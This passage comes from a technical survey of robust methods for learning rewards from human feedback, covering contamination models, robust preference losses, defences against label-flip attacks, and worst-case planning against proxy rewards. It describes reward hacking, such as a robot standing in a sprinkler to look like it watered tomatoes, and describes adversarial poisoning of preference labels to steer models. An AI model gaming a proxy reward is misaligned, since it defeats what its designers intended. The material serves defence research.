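$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. For the mean this is $x - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the true mean, so it grows without limit as $x$ moves away. For the median of a normal distribution it is about 1.25 standard deviations in either direction, however extreme $x$ is. The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is essentially zero for the mean, because one bad value is enough, and one half for the median. The median gets this protection at the price of some precision when the data are clean.

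### Contamination in many dimensions

A reward model has many parameters, and robust estimation is much harder in many dimensions. Suppose each observation consists of 400 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest observation then lies about $\sqrt{400} = 20$ units from the center. If an adversary places 10% of the observations 20 units away, all in the same direction, none is unusually far from the center, but together they move the mean by 2 units. Taking the median of each measurement separately doesn't solve the problem. Each median may be off by only 0.14, but 400 such errors can combine to a distance of 2.8.

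Statisticians had a solution in principle, the Tukey median, which is a point near the middle of the data in every direction. For normal data, its error doesn't grow with dimension. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the approximations get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Huber complained in 1997 that recent proposals seemed impractical even for a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

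Two groups found efficient methods in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, give the full account of one of them. Earlier efficient methods could tolerate only a share of bad data that shrank as dimensions were added. The new methods rely on the fact that bad data can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction, those points must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the center in that direction on average, which adds about $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance there. In the example this is $2^2/0.1 = 40$, where honest data would have a variance of 1. A *filtering* algorithm looks for this excess:

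1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove points that are too extreme in that direction and start again.

The algorithm doesn't need to find every bad point, because the effects of bad points scattered in random directions largely cancel, even though those points may look exactly like good ones. For data with known covariance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the remaining error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, however many dimensions there are.

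Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a naive implementation of their filtering method often removed no outliers. After they tuned the thresholds, it worked in hundreds of dimensions. They also tested it on a well-known genetic dataset whose two main axes of variation reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples destroyed the map, and filtering restored it.

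Filtering requires the analyst to know roughly what honest data look like. Without some limit on how extreme honest values can be, no method can separate a rare but real value from a false one. This assumption is fragile for human feedback, because a small group may honestly care about something most people ignore. For example, residents who use wheelchairs might judge every recording by its crossings. Their feedback would also cluster in one direction, and a filter might remove it.

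### Three methods for preference data

A preference comparison has only two outcomes, so its label, unlike a rating, cannot be an extreme value such as 1,000. A bad label distorts the fit by contradicting the model's prediction. In the usual Bradley–Terry fit, a label to which the model assigns probability $p$ contributes a log-likelihood gradient of magnitude $1-p$ with respect to the score gap. The gradient is therefore largest for labels with a predicted probability near zero.

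Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make the most direct transfer of the contamination model. An attacker inspects a fixed dataset of compared trajectories (records of what an agent did) and changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries, either the labels or the trajectories themselves. Rewards and transitions must be linear functions of $d$ known features. The method first filters the features. It then fits the reward by *trimmed* maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters and the subset of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons that fit each other best:

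$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n).$$

Here $o_n$ is the label and $x_n$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features. The exact solution is hard to find, so the algorithm alternates between choosing the best-fitting comparisons and refitting the parameters to them. In the versions for less complete data, it also builds a set of plausible rewards around the estimate and picks a policy that does well under the worst of them.

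The bound depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the situations a policy will visit. If the comparisons vary in every direction of feature space, the shortfall from the target policy is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, these three factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps $H$ in a trajectory. In the best case it is of order $H^3\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, while the total reward can't exceed $H\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants, the theorem is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H^2$, which is 1% for a ten-step task. A language model's answer counts as one step, so its length doesn't weaken the bound.

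These results are theorems, and evidence that a similar idea helps in practice comes from a method called R³M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives every comparison its own error term $\delta_i$ and fits these together with the reward:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(z_{w,i}) - r(z_{\ell,i}) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|.$$

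Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and $z_{w,i}$ and $z_{\ell,i}$ are the preferred and rejected options. The last term is an *L1 penalty*, which sets an error term to exactly zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit enough. For a given reward, the training algorithm finds the best $\delta_i$ with a simple formula, which caps the influence of any label at $\lambda$.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and $s$ corrupted labels out of $n$. The squared error of the learned reward is then at most proportional to

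$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of situation-action pairs. If the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, the error goes to zero. If a steady 5% of labels are bad, $s/n$ stays at 0.05 and the bound never reaches zero, as Huber's model would lead one to expect.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots with three kinds of artificial label error. It beat the standard fit in every setting except one, where only about 6% of the labels were wrong. With moderate random errors, a hopping robot trained with R³M reached 65% of the return it would get from training on the true reward, compared with 41% for the standard fit. But when they flipped a quarter of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest differences, R³M still beat the standard fit but failed, with the three robots reaching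 only 21%, 26% and 16% of their true-reward returns.

They also applied the idea to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, using $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as each answer's score. In tests with Llama-2 7B and unaltered dialogue data, judged by another language model, R³M's answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time, while ordinary DPO's answers did so 60% of the time.

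R³M caps the influence of a contradictory label but doesn't remove it. Robust statisticians call an estimator *redescending* if the influence of a data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO and four of its variants lack this property, and introduces a loss called Hölder-DPO that has it. Hölder-DPO multiplies a label's influence by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is again the probability the model gives the label. The table below shows how a label's influence changes as $p$ falls, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$. The last column is on its own scale, so only the pattern within each column matters.

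| Probability the model gives the label | Standard loss | R³M | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true preferences exactly and that nearly every flipped label is very unlikely under those preferences. Under these assumptions, the influence of a flipped label vanishes as the model's score for the wrongly rejected answer grows. The result applies to small amounts of contamination near the correct solution and doesn't guarantee that training will reach that solution. If training instead produces a model that is confidently wrong, a redescending loss will cause it to ignore the correct labels that contradict it.

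When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in a task of writing positive film reviews, the average reward fell only slightly. They also flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that data with Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, while one trained with DPO won 58%.

The method also estimates how many labels are bad, but its estimates can be far off. In the film-review task, where 40% of labels were bad, the default setting gave 24%, and other settings of $\gamma$ gave between 25% and 44%. For HH, Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, the estimate was about 25%. R³M used the same dataset for its dialogue task but assigned nonzero error terms to only 1.2% of the comparisons. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but a twentyfold difference suggests that the data alone don't determine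 which labels count as contamination. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged examples, they often found requests that a model should refuse, where both answers had complied. Inconsistent labels in those cases may reflect the lack of a good option more than a mistake. Still, removing the flagged examples improved the results of every training method they tried.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

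The amount of corruption that learning can survive depends greatly on whether the errors are random. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study labels that flip independently with probability $\varepsilon$. They assume that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model's error rate on new comparisons stays near zero for noise rates up to

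$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, and the hidden constant depends on how tight the clusters are. Random flips weaken the majority in each cluster but don't reverse it, so enough data can recover it. The data required grow at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which means about 25 times as much at 40% noise as with clean labels, and 100 times as much at 45%.

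Their experiments with Llama models are consistent with this. Accuracy held up under more noise on statements about a willingness to make acausal trades, which the model represented very differently from their opposites, than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the difference was smaller. But two behaviors are too few to establish a pattern.

Arbitrary errors leave a permanent loss. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, assume that each label independently has probability $\alpha$ of coming from an arbitrary distribution. They prove that an existing algorithm, which replaces the usual logarithmic loss with a squared one, has a shortfall of at most about

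$$\kappa\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}} + \alpha\right),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The first term shrinks with more data and the second doesn't. The previous bound had $\sqrt{\alpha}$ in place of $\alpha$, so for 4% corruption the new analysis reduces that term from 0.2 to 0.04. Apart from the factor $\kappa$, no algorithm can improve on this rate. Whether the usual logarithmic loss has a similar guarantee against arbitrary errors is an open problem.

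However, the bound depends heavily on the factor $\kappa$, which includes a measure of coverage and the term $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards. With a range of 3, that term alone is about 400. A corruption rate of 1% then gives a bound of at least 4, which is larger than the greatest possible loss. The theorem describes how the loss scales but does not provide a safety margin for a particular system.

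Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They study a simple class of policies in which the log-probability of an answer is linear in its features, apart from a normalizing term. For these policies, flipping comparison $i$ changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed vector of length

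$$s_i = \beta\,\|\psi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \psi(x_i, y_{\ell,i})\|,$$

where $\psi$ gives the features of an answer. This length is the same whichever answer the label favors, so the defender can compute it before training, without knowing what the attacker did. Their Trim-K method deletes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$, good and bad alike. For every attack of at most $K$ flips out of $N$, the surviving flips can then change the gradient by at most $K s_{(K+1)}/(N-K)$, where $s_{(K+1)}$ is the largest length left after trimming. A second term accounts for the honest data that the method throws away.

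The experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attack targeted the comparisons with the largest $s_i$, the divergence from a cleanly trained policy was 0.155 without trimming and 0.018 with it. Trimming helped much less against an attack designed to steer the model toward a chosen policy, reducing the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when the versions with and without trimming both had a penalty for moving far from the reference policy. The defender must also choose $K$ well, because the guarantee doesn't apply if $K$ is below the true number of flips, and the method discards a lot of good data if $K$ is far above it.

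### Close calls

Suppose 60% of residents truly prefer recording A to recording B, and 20% of the labels are arbitrary. The observed share for A is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of arbitrary labels that favor A. The result can lie anywhere from 48% to 68%. A city that observes 48% can conclude only that the true share is between 35% and 60%, so it doesn't know which recording most residents prefer. A million more labels wouldn't help. Random errors would be much less harmful, because if 20% of the labels flipped at random, the observed share would be 56% and A would still be ahead.

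If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is arbitrary, a true majority of share $p$ is guaranteed to remain a majority only if $(1-\varepsilon)p$ exceeds one half. The true majority must therefore be larger than 62.5% with 20% contamination, and larger than 55.6% with 10%. The 55.6% threshold comes from the same equation that gave the median's bias of 0.14.

Many real comparisons are probably this close. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared answers from the HH dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and people judged independently, they would split about 67 to 33 on each pair. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so many probably have majorities below 62.5%.

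The theorem behind Hölder-DPO excludes such cases by assuming that flipped labels have negligible probability under the true preferences. A flipped label on a 60–40 pair has a 40% probability. The film-review experiment also excluded such cases, because Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1.

A reward model can partly overcome the problem by pooling comparisons. If the score depends on a few features, clear comparisons elsewhere can resolve what one close pair leaves uncertain. This works when the bad labels are spread out, but in the stronger contamination model $\varepsilon$ is a share of the whole dataset, and the bad labels may be concentrated. Suppose a city collects 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 show a blocked ramp. With 1% contamination, every label about blocked ramps could be false while all the others are correct. The bounds account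 for this through their coverage constants, which become very large when few comparisons bear on some feature. A policy that exploits errors in the reward will tend to rely on those features. Weng and colleagues avoid concentrated errors by assuming that every label has the same chance of corruption.

All of these methods also assume that most labels are good. If most residents share a mistaken belief about what shortens commutes, their labels are part of $P$, so robust estimation will reproduce the mistake.

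### What accuracy hides

Wu tested how corrupted labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels in the HH dataset. The test covered an 86-million-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter language model. The *reward signal*, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, had fallen by half at 16.3% corruption for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one. Yet *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption and was still above 61% at 30%.

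A smaller gap isn't necessarily a problem, because the ranking can stay the same, as with the residents who accidentally pressed the wrong button. Halving every score has the same effect on the RLHF objective as doubling the penalty $\beta$. But the rankings changed too. At 10% corruption, 11% of the model's preferences reversed, and at 50% corruption, 44% did. The scores also depended more on the length of the answer, and even the model trained on pure noise tended to rank answers by length.

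Wu then used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. More worryingly, every corrupted model, even the one at 50%, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

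It also mattered which pairs contained the errors. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a problem for methods that look for implausible labels, since errors on close calls are the least implausible. The result also seems to conflict with the robot experiments, where errors on the clearest pairs did severe damage. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which result is more typical.

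People may not notice such errors even in their own labels. In another part of the study, Wu sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to object in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. If judgments are this easy to overwrite, a close pair may not have a true preference share for $P$ to describe.

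Statistical tests can detect corruption as low as 10%, but they require either several separately trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug that people found only by reading the data, months after the release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, so an analyst who had assumed 10% contamination would have had no guarantee.

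## The case for optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Robust control and robust statistics both leave the agent with a single objective, which it pursues even if that objective is wrong. Since the error lies in the objective, the alternative is to make the uncertainty set contain every reward function consistent with the evidence, and to choose a policy that does tolerably well under the worst of them.

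### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She tests it on maps with dirt paths and grass, and it works. She never thinks about lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and when the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, it drives in.

Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, taking into account where the engineer tested it. A reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior on her maps as one that doesn't, so her choice between them doesn't show which she intended, and both remain plausible.

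Suppose the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ might count the steps and the grass cells. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the engineer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that work well there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

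Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\eta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\eta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the weights the engineer might have written instead. Without $Z(w)$, the formula would favor any reward that gives high scores to every path. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for each possible set of weights, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their methods treats the written reward as $\eta$ demonstrations of good behavior in the training environment.

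The robot then draws a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ from this distribution and picks the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, the shortcut takes three steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes seven steps. The sampled reward functions assign lava −10, 0 and +10 points. The shortcut scores −3 on average and the detour −7, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut scores −13, so a robot that plans for that case takes the detour. Maximizing expected reward over several possible reward functions is the same as maximizing their average, so the uncertainty affects the decision only because the robot plans for the worst case.

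In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector. It received only 50 sensor readings per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Lava covered 5% of each test map. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. Both did worse when the engineer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of cautious planning: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. Liampas (2023) implemented this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot collects new environments in batches, the designer picks the candidate reward that works best in each one, and the answers narrow the distribution over candidate rewards. Until then, the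 robot keeps planning cautiously. In simulated 12-by-12 grids, it adapted quickly to features absent from its training.

### Why a worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to a reward function never changes which policy is best for it, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. But zero points matter a great deal in worst-case planning, unlike in planning for expected reward, because the agent has to compare several reward functions.

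Suppose two rewards are plausible, and action A is 10 points better than action B under the first but 1 point worse under the second. If B counts as zero under both, A scores 10 or −1, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case score chooses B. If A counts as zero under both, B scores −10 or 1, so the agent chooses A. Although the rewards and options are the same in both cases, the agent favors whichever action serves as the baseline and departs from it only if another action is better under every plausible reward.

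Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines, and the robot's average behavior in the training environment worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training maps. This baseline is also sensible for safety because it gives the agent a default that somebody has already observed. The next approach is built around such a default.

### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

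Inverse reward design needs a prior over rewards and planning problems small enough to solve many times, while the method of Laidlaw and colleagues needs only a reference policy and one number. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in some familiar range of behavior, as average speed does in ordinary traffic.

To make this precise, they use a policy's *occupancy measure*, which consists of the shares of time $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ in the formula for expected return. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy and $R$ the intended reward, each shifted and rescaled so that over the reference policy's occupancy measure it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

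$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\tilde R \cdot R\big] = r, \qquad r > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The definition also covers learned rewards, because a reward model that predicts well on the reference policy's answers will correlate with the intended reward on those answers.

A set defined by correlation avoids the main weakness of one defined by a maximum error $c$, because it allows the proxy and the intended reward to differ enormously in situations the reference policy rarely encounters. If a situation takes up one ten-thousandth of the reference policy's time, then at $r = 0.8$ the intended reward there can be about 60 standard deviations lower than expected from the proxy. A blocked on-ramp could be such a situation, since human drivers hardly ever stop on one indefinitely.

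Because training can lead the agent into these situations, the method has to measure how far a policy has moved toward them. The *chi-squared divergence* does this:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence is zero if the two policies spend their time identically. If the ramp is blocked 1% of the time under the reference policy and 50% under a new one, the divergence is about 24. If the ramp were blocked only 0.01% of the time under the reference policy, the divergence would be about 2,500. The KL divergence that RLHF uses would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. Chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes a new policy much more heavily for spending more time in situations that are rare under the reference policy.

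Laidlaw and colleagues also depart from standard RLHF by comparing policies' occupancy measures instead of the probabilities of individual actions. The difference matters in tasks with many steps. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement. In single-step RLHF, the two comparisons are equivalent.

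### Deriving the guarantee

How much worse can a policy do on the intended reward if all we know is $r$? *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, answers this exactly. The difficulty is that the correlation describes the reference policy's situations, while the return depends on the new policy's. They handle this with a *change of measure*. Let $L = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which the new policy visits a situation more often than the reference policy does. Then

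$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L R] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(L-1) R],$$

where the last step uses the fact that $R$ averages zero under the reference policy. For the same reason, this quantity is the policy's improvement over the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues find the worst $R$ with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer. We can treat functions of the situation as vectors, with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[fh]$ as the dot product of $f$ and $h$. Then $\tilde R$ and $R$ are vectors of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $r$. The vector $L-1$ has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along $\tilde R$ is the policy's gain on the proxy, $g = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]$, so by Pythagoras its component perpendicular to $\tilde R$ has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$.

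The intended reward is $r\tilde R$ plus a perpendicular part of length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the direction of that part is all the designer doesn't know. In the worst case, it points directly against the remainder of $L-1$. The improvement is therefore at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

and the reward function that brings it down to this level is

$$R^* = r\tilde R - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L - 1 - g\tilde R}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}}.$$

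The formula holds for any policy that avoids situations the reference policy never visits.

Take $r = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2 is guaranteed an improvement of

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.6 \times \sqrt{2 - 1} = 0.2$$

standard deviations. A second policy has twice the proxy gain but a divergence of 20, and its bound is

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 \times \sqrt{20 - 4} = -0.8.$$

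The second policy may well be better, but its higher proxy score doesn't guarantee this, because the policy is worse than the reference policy under at least one reward function consistent with everything the designer knows.

For the second policy, the worst-case reward is $R^* = 1.1\tilde R - 0.15(L-1)$. If a situation scores three standard deviations above average on the proxy and the policy visits it 41 times as often as the reference policy does ($L = 41$), its worst-case reward is $3.3 - 6 = -2.7$. The imaginary opponent can't make rewards this low everywhere, because $R^*$ must keep a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with the proxy. This makes the method less pessimistic than robust methods that let the opponent choose the worst reward for each state separately.

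Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a simpler bound,

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

which gives 0.19 and −0.85 for the two policies. The two bounds always agree about which policies are guaranteed to beat the reference policy. Both are positive exactly when

$$g > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

At $r = 0.8$, the proxy gain must exceed 60% of the distance $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ that the policy has moved. At $r = 0.3$ it must exceed 95%, which leaves almost no room for movement that doesn't raise the proxy directly.

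### Occupancy regularization in practice

Each bound leads to a training objective. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where the proxy is in its original units and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is its standard deviation. They call the method *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO). It estimates $L$ with a classifier that learns to tell the new policy's situations from the reference policy's. If the classifier gives odds of four to one that a situation came from the new policy, then $L$ is about 4.

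They tested the method in five environments. Two were highway traffic and the diabetes simulation, where the proxy is the cost of treatment and the intended reward is the patient's health. The third was a simulated pandemic whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the intended reward. The table gives the median return on the intended reward.

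| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

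Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every environment, while training with the occupancy penalty did better than the reference policy in all of them. In traffic and glucose control, the penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the intended reward would have. In the pandemic environment it achieved little of that improvement, and in RLHF its advantage over the standard KL penalty was small. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the intended reward, which a real designer couldn't do.

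### Max-min training in practice

Liu and colleagues instead train on the exact worst case, which is the max-min problem

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{R}\; J(\pi, R),$$

with $R$ ranging over all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. Because the inner minimum has a formula, the agent simply maximizes $r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$, and no second network has to play the opponent. They also found that the classifier in the original ORPO was undertrained, so that policies still visited situations almost unknown to the reference policy. To separate this problem from the choice of objective, they included a version of ORPO with a longer-trained classifier.

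The two papers use the same five environments. The worst-case returns in the table exclude situations the reference policy never visits, and the reference policy's own worst-case return is zero by definition. The papers report different returns for the reference policies, so the intended returns are comparable only within each table.

| Environment | $r$ | Intended return: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst-case return: ORPO | ORPO, longer-trained | Max-min |
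|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, often by a very large factor, although the longer-trained ORPO did better in the tomato environment. Max-min training also beat the reference policy on the intended reward in all five environments, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic environment. ORPO did better than max-min training on the intended reward in the traffic, tomato and RLHF environments.

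However, every worst-case return in the table is negative. An agent that copied the reference policy would score zero, so a perfect solution to the max-min problem would score at least zero, but training didn't find one. In traffic, the max-min policy's proxy gain was 3.6, while its worst-case return implies a distance of about 280 from the reference policy. A guarantee at $r = 0.3$ would have required a gain of at least 95% of that distance. The language model came much closer, since the same formula would have given a bound of about zero if the true correlation had been 0.5 instead of 0.4. So the experiments show that the method can greatly reduce the possible loss, but none of the policies in them had a guaranteed gain over this set of rewards.

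The choice of $r$ is another weak point. Liu and colleagues trained with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one with the best worst-case return, which can be done without knowing the intended reward. But for any fixed policy with a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher $r$ improves the worst case, because it shrinks the set of plausible rewards. The procedure therefore partly favors optimistic assumptions about the proxy, and it doesn't identify the true correlation. The results are also sensitive to $r$. In traffic, max-min training beat the reference policy on the intended reward at only two of the nine values, 0.3 and 0.4.

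Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$, and suggest estimating it from a sample of situations where someone can supply the intended reward. If 100 independent samples gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the guaranteed improvement in the earlier example would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02.

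### Assuming more about the reward

Ruling out more reward functions can strengthen the guarantee. Liu and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with unknown, non-negative weights. The opponent can then change only the weights.

In the two environments where Liu and colleagues tried this, it produced positive worst-case returns of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, the guaranteed improvements that the larger set didn't yield. ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41 by the same measure. But when they let the opponent use the features of the intended reward, including ones missing from the proxy, the method's returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The missing features, commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, were what made the proxies wrong.

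The worst-case weights may also help a designer see which features a policy exploits. In traffic, though, the weights emphasized acceleration during training but the gap between cars in the final evaluation. This discrepancy makes the weights hard to interpret, though it may occur because training works with transformed features.

### When the distribution of feedback is uncertain

The methods so far allow for errors in the reward. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) allows for errors in the distribution of the data. The learner chooses parameters $\theta$ that minimize the worst average loss over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

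$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, P_0) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO, where $z$ is a prompt with two answers and a label. The paper addresses cases where a model's users differ from the people whose preferences it was trained on. If most of the raters want sympathy when they describe stress at work, a model trained on their choices will disappoint users who want practical advice.

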